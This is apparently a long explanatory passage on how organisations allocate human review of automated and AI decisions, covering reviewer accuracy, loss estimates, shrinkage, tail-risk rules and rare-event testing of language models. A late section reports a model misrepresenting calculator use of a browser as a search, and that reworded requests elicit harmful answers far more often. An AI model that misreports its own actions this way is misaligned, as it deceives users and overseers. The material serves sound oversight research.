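| Model's belief before the review | Up | 49.1% | 0% |
| Belief after the human's answer | Down | 0% | 40.4% |
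| Belief after the human's answer | Up | 0% | 23.0% |

In the mixed setting, an error in the model's belief changed which action seemed best before the review. The human's answer then appeared to correct a mistake, but it only confirmed the action an accurate model would have chosen. The two percentages add up to 100, probably because the simulation has only a few possible signals, so a shift in each direction affects one whole group of cases. In the safe-action setting, the cautious action still seemed best before the review, but an error in the model's belief after the human's answer could make a riskier action look better.

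An organisation therefore has two sets of probabilities to check. It can compare the model's scores with outcomes, and do the same separately for the cases reviewers flagged and the cases they passed. The researchers chose a shift of 1 as an illustration and don't present it as a typical error. They also warn that a lower calibration error doesn't guarantee fewer false positives near a threshold.

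### The size of the harm

Closed cases are the natural source for estimating the size of the harm. A bank, for example, can look up how much it lost to each fraud after recoveries. The calculation needs the average loss, which a few large losses can dominate. Suppose 98% of frauds cost $100 and 2% cost $20,000, for an average of $498. A sample of 30 frauds has a 55% chance of containing none of the expensive ones. From such a sample, the bank would estimate the loss at $100. If blocking an honest payment loses $40, the bank would then set its threshold for blocking at 29% instead of 7.4%.

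Records also leave out harms that nobody reports, such as the loss of a customer who switches banks without complaining after a blocked payment. Harms too rare to have happened yet are missing too, and have to be estimated by other methods.

For harms without a price, an organisation can ask people at what probability they would switch between the two actions. A doctor who would call a patient back at a 2% probability of cancer treats a missed cancer as 49 times as bad as a needless recall. The thresholds people give can be far from those the expected harms would justify, as with the physicians who set their thresholds for treating tuberculosis about ten times too high.

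When people disagree about the losses, it helps to check whether the disagreement changes which cases get reviewed. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* suggests keeping the probability estimates fixed and ranking the cases under each proposed set of losses. In the X-ray test described earlier, ranking with the wrong losses at a 20% budget selected none of the images that the right losses selected. Even at a 50% budget, the two selections shared only about a third of their images. When the selections differ this much, managers have to settle the losses before they can allocate any reviews.

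Sometimes one source of information is best whatever the losses are. Guo and colleagues check for this by repeating their calculation for a range of decision thresholds from 0 to 1. They compared five image models by how much each would add to radiologists' reports when diagnosing heart problems. One model added the most at every threshold, so a hospital could choose it without agreeing on how bad each error is.

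### The reviewer's accuracy

Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity when harm is rare, because only harmful cases count towards it. If 1% of cases are harmful, 1,000 reviews will include about ten harmful ones. A reviewer who catches nine of them has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 56% to almost 100%. The other 990 cases are enough to estimate her specificity to within about 1.4 percentage points. Planting known harmful cases among the ordinary ones gives a faster estimate of sensitivity. Planting too many will overstate it, though, because people find a larger share of what they are looking for when it is common.

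Records of past decisions can show what a reviewer adds to the model, without any special test. Guo and colleagues' method needs records that contain the model's output, the human decision and the true outcome. It finds the best action for each model output alone, then the best action for each combination of model output and human decision. The value of the human decisions is the difference in average loss between the two.

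Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 payments that all had the same score. Allowing a fraudulent payment causes a loss of 100, and blocking an honest payment causes a loss of 10.

| Analyst's past decision | Fraudulent | Honest | Loss if the bank allows them | Loss if the bank blocks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 91 | 6,000 | 910 |
| Passed | 30 | 819 | 3,000 | 8,190 |
| All payments | 90 | 910 | 9,000 | 9,100 |

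Without the analyst, the bank does best to allow all the payments, at a loss of 9,000. With her decisions, it blocks the payments she flagged and allows the rest, at a loss of 3,910. Her reviews are therefore worth 5.09 each. The calculation assumes that she will make future decisions in the same way, but it doesn't require a theory of how she makes them. The records may mislead if she could see the model's score when she made those decisions and can't now.

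More detailed records can make the estimate worse. If the analyst gave her confidence on a 100-point scale, most combinations of score and confidence would occur only a few times, and the action that looked best for each would partly reflect luck. To guard against this, Guo and colleagues find the best actions on one part of the data and test them on the rest. If the results are much worse on the second part, they merge similar values to halve the number of distinct ones, and try again.

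The true outcome is often another person's opinion, which makes a reviewer's accuracy hard to measure when people disagree. Suppose a perfect reviewer handles cases like B, where 9% are harmful, and the organisation judges her against a panel with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Only 64% of the cases that the panel calls harmful really are, so the perfect reviewer would appear to have a sensitivity of 64%. A reviewer who made the same mistakes as the panel would appear perfect. Measured accuracy also depends on the rule for combining opinions. In the X-ray study, a condition counted as present only if at least three of the other four radiologists reported it, so a two–two split counted as absent.

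Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of heart diagnosis by using blood tests as the ground truth. On about 12,000 X-rays, the radiologists' reports added information to each of the five models' predictions, and each model's predictions added information to the reports. The study measured this with a score that rewards any improvement in the predicted probability, however small. The result therefore shows that the radiologists had information that the models' predictions lacked, but not how often that information would have changed what a hospital did.

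### Reviewers who change over time

An accurate estimate of a reviewer's skill can go out of date within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop-based mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 90%, a drop of that size would lower the value of reviewing case B from 6.53 to 5.52. Mou and colleagues also found nine people whose image-labelling accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks. These nine were selected because their accuracy fell, so part of the decline may be chance.

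Using only recent verdicts keeps the estimate current but makes it less precise. If a reviewer was right in 45 of her last 50 checked cases, the estimate of her accuracy is uncertain by about eight percentage points in each direction. Mou and colleagues train a model to decide whether to send a reviewer the next case, based on the image and her recent record of right and wrong answers. Unlike the fatigue model of Zhang and colleagues, theirs doesn't assume that her accuracy follows a particular curve. On everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it beat a standard method that ignores time, though all the reviewers in the tests were simulated.

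The model learns whether the reviewer was right only on cases that it sent her. When it decides a case itself, it keeps the last recorded result. If a tired reviewer makes a mistake and the model stops sending her cases, it will have no evidence that she has recovered after lunch. Sending her an occasional test case would provide some evidence.

### Acting on the verdict, and the time it takes

A correct verdict prevents harm only if someone carries it out. When every verdict has the same chance of taking effect, and the default action stands otherwise, the value of a review is multiplied by that chance. If 80% of verdicts take effect, a review of case B is worth 6.12 instead of 7.65.

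Counting verdicts can overstate the value of reviews, because the verdicts that fail to take effect may matter more than the rest. Suppose 90% of an analyst's blocks take effect, but the 10% that come too late involve half the money at stake. Her reviews then achieve only half their potential value. A bank should therefore weight each verdict by the loss it would prevent if it took effect.

People's use of advice from AI systems suggests that the shortfall can be large. Guo and colleagues analysed a dataset in which 1,088 people made predictions in four tasks, before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The advice reduced their average squared error by only 12% to 37% as much as it would have if they had combined it ideally with their own judgements. Tasks with more to gain didn't always show more improvement. In an experiment on fake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the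 information available, and people's own judgements about 15%. After people saw the AI's prediction, their final judgements contained about 30%. An organisation might use its own reviewers' advice better than these people used a machine's, but it can find out only by recording what happened after each verdict.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a log for this purpose. Each entry gives the reviewer's action, the time, a reason and any later correction. Lonkar would count four outcomes: machine errors the reviewer corrected, machine errors she accepted, correct outputs she changed unnecessarily, and unclear cases she escalated. The first two counts give the share of errors she catches. To calculate her specificity, the organisation would also have to count the correct outputs she left alone, which aren't among the four.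 The proposal is theoretical, with no data on how well such a log works.

The same log can supply review times, with some care. The time between opening and closing a case includes interruptions such as phone calls and lunch. The data also omits reviews still open at extraction, which tend to be the long ones. The average review time determines how many reviews fit into a week, so using the median is misleading. If nine reviews in ten take 4 minutes and the tenth takes 64, the median is 4 minutes but the average is 10. For case B, using the median would give a value per minute of 1.91 instead of the correct 0.76.

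### Why the top of the list looks too good

Suppose reviewing any one of 100 cases would avoid a loss of 1, and the estimates of that value are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The five highest estimates will average about 3, so a manager who reviews those five cases will expect to avoid a loss of about 15 but will actually avoid 5. The gap arises because choosing the highest estimates favours cases whose value was overestimated.

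In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and showed that it is general. With three equally good options and errors of the same size, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a shortfall of about two standard deviations for 30 options. The effect shrinks when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than the original paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the average shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart.

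The estimated value of review is biased upward even before anyone ranks the cases, because it can't fall below zero. Suppose the true probability of harm in case A is 1%, but the estimate is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The estimated value of review is then either 0 or 1.31, which averages 0.66, while the true value is 0.41.

The standard correction is *shrinkage*, which pulls each estimate towards the average of similar cases. If y is the estimate, m the average, σ the standard deviation of the error and τ the standard deviation of the true values, the corrected estimate is

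m + b(y − m), where b = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The data can supply τ. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so subtracting the error variance from the observed variance gives the variance of the true values. In the example, the estimates and the errors both have a variance of about 1. That makes τ and b zero, and all 100 estimates return to 1, which is correct.

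Now suppose the true values do vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The top five estimates will average about 3.26. Since b is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, the corrected average is 1.45, which matches the true average value of those five reviews. If each review costs 2, using the raw estimates would mean doing all five, while using the corrected ones would mean doing none.

When all the errors are equally large, shrinkage changes how many reviews seem worthwhile but not the order of the cases. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, find a similar distinction in experiments that compare versions of a product. The uncorrected averages worked well for choosing the best version, but the best method for predicting how well that version would perform depended on the size of the real differences. When the versions were nearly equal, the best method was *cross-fitting*, which uses one part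 of the data to select the winner and another part to measure it. A bank could use cross-fitting by choosing its most valuable types of case from one month's records and estimating their value from the next month's.

Shrinkage can change the order when some estimates are less precise than others. Suppose the average value and τ are both 1. A familiar type of payment has an estimated value of 2.5 with an error of 0.2, and a new type has an estimated value of 4 with an error of 2. After shrinkage, the familiar type is worth 2.44 and the new type 1.60. *SAGE* (2026), a paper about improving prompts for language models, uses the same formula and notes that precise estimates keep almost all of their value, while noisy ones move most of the way to the average.

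Without this correction, types of case with few records will appear too often at both ends of the list. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example from Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the smallest 3% of schools, about four times as many as their share would predict. Very small schools are also overrepresented among the lowest-scoring schools, because a few pupils can move a small school's average a long way in either direction.

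Shrinkage can do harm if it uses the wrong comparison group. Pulling the estimate for an AI agent's database commands towards the average for card payments would hide a real difference in stakes. Shrinkage also leaves out what the organisation would learn by reviewing a new type of payment.

### Which input to measure

Better estimates take time and money, so an organisation has to choose which inputs to measure more precisely. The *partial value of perfect information* is the expected gain from learning one uncertain input exactly before deciding.

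Suppose there is time to review either case A or case D, and the reviewer's sensitivity on cases like D is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. If it is 0.9, reviewing D is worth 4.45. If it is 0.5, she misses too many destructive commands for the system to trust her all-clear, so the review is worth nothing. Without knowing which figure is right, the system has to use the average, 0.7, which is also too low for it to trust her all-clear. It therefore sends her case A, for a gain of 0.405.

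If the organisation could learn her sensitivity first, it would give the slot to D when the answer is 0.9 and to A when it is 0.5. The expected gain would be

0.5 × 4.45 + 0.5 × 0.405 = 2.43.

Knowing her sensitivity is therefore worth 2.43 − 0.405, or 2.02, each time this choice comes up. That is about 85 times the value of learning whether case A's probability of harm is 0.5% or 1.5%, which would be worth only 0.02 because it would just save the organisation from acting on a few unreliable flags.

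A real test gives imperfect information. Suppose the organisation plants ten harmful commands like D among the reviewer's cases. If she catches at least eight, it should start giving the slot to D. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.9 passes this test 93% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 passes 5%. The test is worth 1.45 per slot, about 70% of the value of perfect knowledge. If it costs 300 and the choice comes up once a day, it will pay for itself in about seven months, provided her sensitivity doesn't change.

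### Calculating it when many inputs are uncertain

Usually dozens of inputs are uncertain at once, and no simple formula gives the answer. If x is the input of interest, the partial value of perfect information is

E[max E(value of plan | x)] − max E(value of plan).

The first term is the average result of choosing the best plan after learning x, and the second is the result of choosing the best plan now. The traditional method is a nested simulation. An outer loop draws possible values of x. For each one, an inner loop draws the other inputs many times, averages the result of each plan and picks the plan with the best average. The computer then averages these best results over the outer loop.

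Nested simulation has its own optimizer's curse. With few inner draws, the averages are noisy, and picking the highest one overstates what the knowledge is worth. Using many inner draws reduces this bias but leaves time for only a few values of x. *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) demonstrates this with a model that compares two drugs and has 19 uncertain inputs. In the model, knowing the two response rates is worth £248.

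| Method | Model runs | Estimate | Standard error | Upward bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, 10 outer and 1,000 inner draws | 10,000 | £233 | £140 | £1 |
| Nested, 100 outer and 100 inner draws | 10,000 | £223 | £49 | £14 |
| Nested, 1,000 outer and 10 inner draws | 10,000 | £352 | £25 | £131 |
| Nested, 10,000 outer and 1,000 inner draws | 10 million | £244 | £4 | £1 |
| Regression | 10,000 | £235 | £16 | £2 |

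The last row is Strong and colleagues' method, which needs no inner loop. The analyst runs the model many times, drawing all the inputs at random each time, and records the value of each plan. For each plan, she then fits a smooth curve relating its value to x. In any one run, a plan's value equals its average for that x plus a deviation due to the other inputs. The deviations average zero, so the curve estimates the average that the inner loop would calculate. For each run, the analyst takes the height of the highest curve at that run's x. The average of these heights, minus the best plan's overall average, is the partial value of perfect information.

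The researchers estimate that a nested simulation would need about ten million runs to match what regression achieves with 10,000. Fitting the curves took about a second. In the choice between A and D, the uncertain input has only two possible values, so the regression amounts to sorting the runs into two groups and averaging each.

The saving in computation matters when each run of the model simulates a week of queues, reviewer fatigue and changing workloads, but it matters little if the model is only the formula for the value of one review, which a computer can evaluate millions of times in a moment. An organisation can also reuse runs it made for another purpose, and apply the method to one input after another without running the model again.

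The simplest version of the curve-fitting works poorly when many inputs interact. With six coefficients for each input, five interacting inputs need 7,776 (6⁵) coefficients, which is close to the number of runs in the example. Strong and colleagues offer a more flexible alternative, a Gaussian process, which took about three minutes. In *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information*, Strong, Oakley and colleagues later extended the regression method to the value of collecting a limited amount of data, such as the test with ten planted commands. But *Efficient Value of Information Calculation Using a Nonparametric Regression Approach* (2016) noted that analysts still seldom reported such values because the usual nested simulations took so much computing.

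Inputs can be worth more together than separately. In the drug model, knowing the response rates was worth £248, but also knowing how much a response improves patients' quality of life raised the value to £841. Guo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the correct action depends on whether two random bits match, so knowing only one bit is worthless. An organisation should therefore estimate the combined value of all the inputs that a single test would reveal. For instance, a batch of planted cases can show a reviewer's sensitivity, specificity and speed at the same time.

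## Rare and very large harms

The cases that matter most for safety often have the least data. A harm that happens once in 10,000 cases leaves few or no records, so an organisation has to estimate its probability and size from very little data. A modest error in either estimate can change the default action, and therefore the value of every review.

When reviewers find no harm in n randomly chosen cases, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the share of all cases that are harmful. If that share is q, the probability that all n cases are harmless is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when nq is about 3. Regulators expect drug companies to use this limit for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

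Suppose an organisation reviews 3,000 random commands of the same type as case D, the agent's command that might wipe a database, and finds none harmful. The rate of harmful commands could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. With an L of 10,000 and a c of 10, the decision threshold is 10/10,010, or 1 in 1,001. The two rates are almost equal, so the organisation can't tell from these reviews whether to allow or block the commands.

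The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every harmful command. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was and how many people it covered. If the reviewer catches only 90% of harmful commands, the limit rises to 1 in 900.

Whether the system should now allow the commands depends on how firmly the organisation held its earlier estimate that 0.5% were harmful. If it gave that estimate the same weight as finding one harmful command in 200 reviews, then 3,000 more reviews with no harmful commands lower the estimate to 1 in 3,200, and the system should allow them. If it gave the estimate the same weight as finding five in 1,000, the new estimate is 5 in 4,000, or 1 in 800, and the system should still block them.

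Showing that a rate is below the threshold takes about 3(c + L)/c clean reviews, a number that grows roughly in proportion to L. It is 33 when L is 100, about 3,000 when L is 10,000 and about 300,000 when L is 1,000,000.

### How the size of the harm changes the ranking

The table changes L in case D and keeps everything else the same, including the 0.5% probability of harm and the reviewer's sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.95.

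| L in case D | Default | Value of review | Order of the four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Allow | 4.00 | B, D, A, C |
| 2,000 | Block | 8.45 | D, B, A, C |
| 10,000 | Block | 4.45 | B, D, A, C |
| 1,000,000 | Block | 0 | B, A, then C and D equal |

Up to an L of 1,990, the system allows the command by default, and review helps by catching harmful commands. Each extra unit of L raises the value of review by ps, or 0.0045. Above 1,990, the system blocks by default, and review helps only by releasing harmless commands. Each extra unit of L lowers the value of review by p(1 − s), or 0.0005, because the reviewer sometimes releases a harmful command. The value reaches zero at about 18,900, and beyond that the system should block the command regardless of the reviewer's decision.

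With an L of 1,000,000, she would have to catch more than 99.8% of harmful commands for her review to be worth anything. Three such reviewers, each required to approve every command, would together catch that many if their mistakes were independent, and their combined review would be worth 3.53. But reviewers with the same training who look at the same screen will probably miss some of the same harmful commands.

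Some organisations allow such commands anyway because blocking them annoys users. A review then seems to be worth about 4,500, but the organisation should correct the default before it assigns any reviewers, as in the original case D.

Blocking a command can also do very serious harm, for example if the command is part of restoring a hospital's records. If L is 1,000,000 and c is 1,000, both losses are 100 times those in the original case D, and the value of review is also 100 times as high, at 445. Among severe cases, human review is most needed where either mistake would do serious harm.

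### Asking experts, and settling for a range

When no records exist, an organisation can ask experts how bad the harm would be. The best reason to do this is that experts often know parts of the harm, such as how long a backup takes to restore and how many customers would lose service. Their answers can still differ enormously. Suppose three experts put L in case D at 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. A review is worth 4.45 if the organisation uses the median, 10,000, but nothing if it uses the average, 337,000.

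If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected loss depends on the average of their answers, and 99% of that average comes from one expert. Blocking everything because of that expert's answer loses 9.95 per command. Following the reviewer instead would lose only 1.00 per command if L is really 1,000, but about 500 if L is really 1,000,000.

The organisation may not need a single figure. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises making exact predictions from weak evidence and argues for reporting the range that the data and credible assumptions support. People can often agree on a range when they would dispute any single number. In case D, someone who thinks L is 20,000 and someone who thinks it is a billion should both block the command without review. Asking the experts whether L is above 18,900 is therefore more useful than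 asking for its exact size.

But a range that includes 18,900 doesn't determine the plan, and neither does a probability range that includes the threshold. In either case, the organisation needs a rule for choosing within the range.

### Smallest worst loss or smallest worst regret

After the 3,000 clean reviews, the rate of harm in commands like D could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 900. Suppose nobody has time to review any more of them. The expected loss is up to 11.1 for allowing a command and at most 10 for blocking it. A rule that minimises the worst expected loss would block every command.

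*Minimax regret* instead looks at each action's regret, which is how much worse it is than the action that would have been better. The largest possible regret is M₁ = 1.1 from allowing and M₂ = 10 from blocking. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when the evidence doesn't settle which of two actions is better, this rule always divides the cases between them. It allows a share of M₂/(M₁ + M₂), here 90%, which reduces the largest expected regret to M₁M₂/(M₁ + M₂), or about 1.

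The worst-loss rule gives a guarantee that holds at any rate in the range, which is valuable to an organisation that can't tolerate being wrong. If there are 1,000 such commands a day and none is harmful, that guarantee costs 10,000 a day. Minimax regret avoids most of this cost, and the allowed commands produce evidence about the true rate. But if the rate is 1 in 900, one destructive command a day will go ahead. Users may also object when the system blocks their command and allows an identical one.

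Both rules depend heavily on where the range ends. With a 99% upper limit instead of a 95% one, minimax regret would allow 59% of the commands instead of 90%.

### Minimising the worst tail of losses

*Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. The table applies it to case D with an L of 10,000.

| What the system does | Average loss | Average of the worst 1% |
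|---|---|---|
| Allows the command | 50 | 5,000 |
| Follows the reviewer | 5.50 | 510 |
| Blocks the command | 9.95 | 10 |

Following the reviewer has the lowest average loss, but blocking carries by far the least risk of a very large loss. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost one database has good reason to care more about that risk, because it wouldn't survive to benefit from the lower average. Blocking a command instead of reviewing it raises the average loss by 4.45.

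The criterion can be too cautious or too lax in ordinary cases. Applied to case B alone, it would also favour blocking, at a loss of 7.7 per case, because the reviewer misses 0.9% of such cases and those misses make up most of the worst 1%. When the criterion is applied to all cases together, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, the problem becomes one of finding a cut-off and counting only the part of each loss above it. With a cut-off of 100, mistakes in cases A to C would not count, so the organisation with one reviewer would have no reason to do its 32 daily reviews of B cases, which avoid a loss of 245.

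Estimating the tail is also difficult. With 1,000 past cases, the average of the worst 1% depends on only ten of them. Löhr and colleagues point out that estimated probabilities are least reliable in the tail. Their method uses a range of probabilities, which widens when the model has seen few similar cases, and chooses the prediction whose worst case is least bad. In tests that included unfamiliar data, it avoided catastrophic decisions and gave up little average performance. However, it deliberately distorts the predictions. In one example that uses exact probabilities instead of a range, the true probabilities are 80% and 20%, but the best prediction for the tail is 61% and 39%. A bank should keep such numbers separate from the calibrated probabilities it uses to rank cases.

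A tail criterion can also change who benefits. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) allocates a limited number of treatments to improve the worst outcomes, even though this lowers average welfare. The rule didn't use race, but in the paper's data it moved treatment towards Black people because they were more often among the worst off.

### Reserving time for severe cases

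An organisation can also reserve part of its reviewers' time for severe categories, regardless of their rank. This doesn't require precise estimates of probability or loss, and it protects against an error that drops a whole category from the list. The organisation can calculate what it gives up from the shadow price. If the organisation with one reviewer reserves 100 of her 400 minutes, it gives up ten reviews of B cases, which would have avoided a loss of 76 a day.

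The reserve breaks even if it prevents one loss of 10,000 every 131 days, or one of 1,000,000 every 36 years. Managers can discuss whether that is plausible even if they can't estimate L. The reserve will probably catch nothing for long periods, while the 76 a day is lost for certain. The reviewer may also become less alert if she never finds anything, so some of the reserved time should go to planted test cases.

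The reserved reviews also provide data if the organisation chooses them at random within the category. If each review takes two minutes, 100 minutes a day allows 3,000 reviews in 60 days, but 300,000 would take about 16 years. For the largest harms, the reserve can catch individual mistakes but won't show that the category is safe.

A reserve is most useful for severe cases that the organisation can't block without unacceptable losses. Where blocking loses little, as in case D with an L of 1,000,000, it prevents more harm than the reviewer could and leaves her time free for ordinary cases.

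### Losses with no typical size

As with the bank's frauds, a few large losses can dominate the average L, and the problem is harder when losses have no upper limit. Suppose every harmful case loses at least 100, and the chance that a loss exceeds x is (100/x)^1.1. The average loss is 1,100, but 53% of it comes from losses so large that only one harmful case in 1,000 reaches them. More than a third of samples of 1,000 harmful cases would contain no such loss. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that such situations have no "typical" disaster, and that separating probability from payoff is a mistake.

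Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, notes that past experience gives only limited information about how widely outcomes can vary. Allowing for that uncertainty makes the tail of the distribution fatter, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly. Under common assumptions about how people value consumption, the expected value of one extra unit of consumption then becomes infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, the analyst must limit how bad a catastrophe can be, and the conclusion then depends on that limit.

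Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that fat tails alone don't produce an infinite result. The harm from falling consumption must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how unlikely it was to hit, which no real society would do. Nordhaus also found that the tail of past collapses in consumption wasn't fat enough for the theorem to apply. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the particular formalism.

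Nordhaus also objects that the theorem describes expected losses but contains no policy choice, and this objection is more useful for allocating reviews. A tail can dominate the expected loss and still be irrelevant to the decision, for example if no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes. In case D, the tail can be irrelevant for a different reason. Once the average L is above 18,900, the system should block the command, and a fatter tail doesn't change that decision. The tail matters much more for commands that the organisation must sometimes allow, because it then determines how much to spend on better reviewers and backups.

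This holds only if blocking is safe. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) makes the strongest case for caution, arguing that where ruin is possible, more uncertainty about a model raises the probability of ruin and should lead to more conservative decisions. The argument is persuasive when stopping is known to be harmless, but it helps less when an agent issues a command to shut down an overheating pump, because either allowing or blocking the command could end in disaster.

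### Estimating rare failures of AI systems

Software can test an AI system far more often than people can review its decisions, but simply running more tests is still too slow for the rarest failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes ten million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate.

They reduced the number by using the fact that failures cluster. On one type of school maths problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method, called importance sampling, learns which inputs cause failures, tests those more often and gives each failure found there less weight. The weights work like those that correct for unequal chances of review. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing. It showed that failure rates differed by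 a factor of up to 2.4 among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than they would need if they sampled the original model repeatedly.

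Their results show that a single test can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts at each. Rewording one request raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. An organisation could be badly wrong to stop reviewing a type of request because one version of it tested as safe.

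Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained an altered copy of the model instead, and suggest using the estimates to decide where to put manual oversight. They tested events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the tests that were easiest to verify, but estimates from 128 samples could still be wrong by a factor of about 16. The tests used two small models and events with known probabilities, such as the appearance of certain words, so the accuracy may not carry over to a large agent that deletes files.

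Other methods need less access or preparation. The method in Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, does not require altering the model. During sampling, it shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure. The method in Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only a model's answers, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts were artificial, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

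Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment is less precise. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test request was to produce a dangerous answer, fitted a line to the ten riskiest and extended it to far more requests. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Safety training doesn't necessarily fix forecasts that are too low. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that lowering every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so the forecast can still understate the worst case.

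OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which the company replays past conversations with a new model and counts the failures. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors about ten times as big. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

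If the probability estimate were off by a factor of 1.5, the value of reviewing case D would be between 1.9 and 6.1 instead of 4.45, and D would still rank ahead of B per minute. Overestimating the probability by a factor of ten would make the review seem worthless. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that low estimates miss real failures and high ones can send auditors to the wrong place. A forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten can help to choose which categories get reserved time, but it is too rough to set a default near the threshold. Rare-event methods also mostly estimate how often a failure happens, while *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats expected severity as something to assess separately.

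### Failures that no score anticipates

Most of these methods require someone to define the failure in advance. A risk score based on past failures has the same limitation and may rank a new kind of failure very low. To find new kinds, reviewers have to look at ordinary cases without a fixed idea of what might be wrong.

OpenAI's automated audit of replayed conversations was open-ended in this way. Before release, it would have caught "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search. This was the only new type of misaligned behaviour the company found in the traffic it studied. Such audits still miss the rarest failures. One that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

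Human reviewers see far fewer cases. If a bank reviews 180 randomly chosen low-risk payments a day, a new fault that affects 1 in 10,000 of them will take 56 days on average to appear in a review, and 167 days to have a 95% chance of appearing. The reviewer also has to recognise the fault and be able to report it. If her form only lets her mark whether a payment is fraudulent, she can't report that the software charged a customer twice. If she spent an hour a day following up anything odd, the organisation with one reviewer would complete about 46 fewer other reviews a day.

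A severe new failure may well do harm before anyone notices it, so it also helps to limit the damage any failure can do. If better backups reduced L in case D from 10,000 to 1,000, the expected loss with review would fall from 5.50 to 1.00 per command. The backups would also protect against kinds of destructive commands that nobody had thought to look for.

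## When people adapt to the review rule

The calculations so far have taken each case's probability of harm as given. This is reasonable for a mammogram, but taxpayers and fraudsters pay attention to how an organisation chooses which cases to review. If a tax agency always audits the returns with the largest deductions, people who want to cheat will learn to claim slightly less. The more predictable the ranking is, the more easily they can work out which returns won't be audited.

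Game theorists call this kind of problem an *inspection game*. They began studying it in the 1960s to help verify arms-control treaties, and later applied it to accounting, insurance and pollution (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995).

### Why the best rule is random

Suppose an online marketplace receives 1,000 new listings a day, each from a different seller, and publishes them by default. A seller who lists an unsafe product gains 10 if it gets through and loses 90, mostly in a forfeited deposit, if a reviewer catches it. Reviewers catch 90% of the unsafe listings they check. If r is the chance of a review, the seller's expected gain from cheating is

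10(1 − 0.9r) − 90(0.9r) = 10 − 90r.

This is zero when r is 1/9, or about 11%. Above that, cheating loses money on average.

Suppose also that 100 of the sellers would list an unsafe product if it paid, and that the marketplace has time for 130 reviews a day. If it always reviews the 130 most expensive listings, the other 870 sellers will find out that nobody checks theirs. If these 100 are spread evenly among all the sellers, 87 of them will list unsafe products. If the marketplace instead chooses 130 listings at random, every listing has a 13% chance of review, and no seller can expect to profit from listing an unsafe product.

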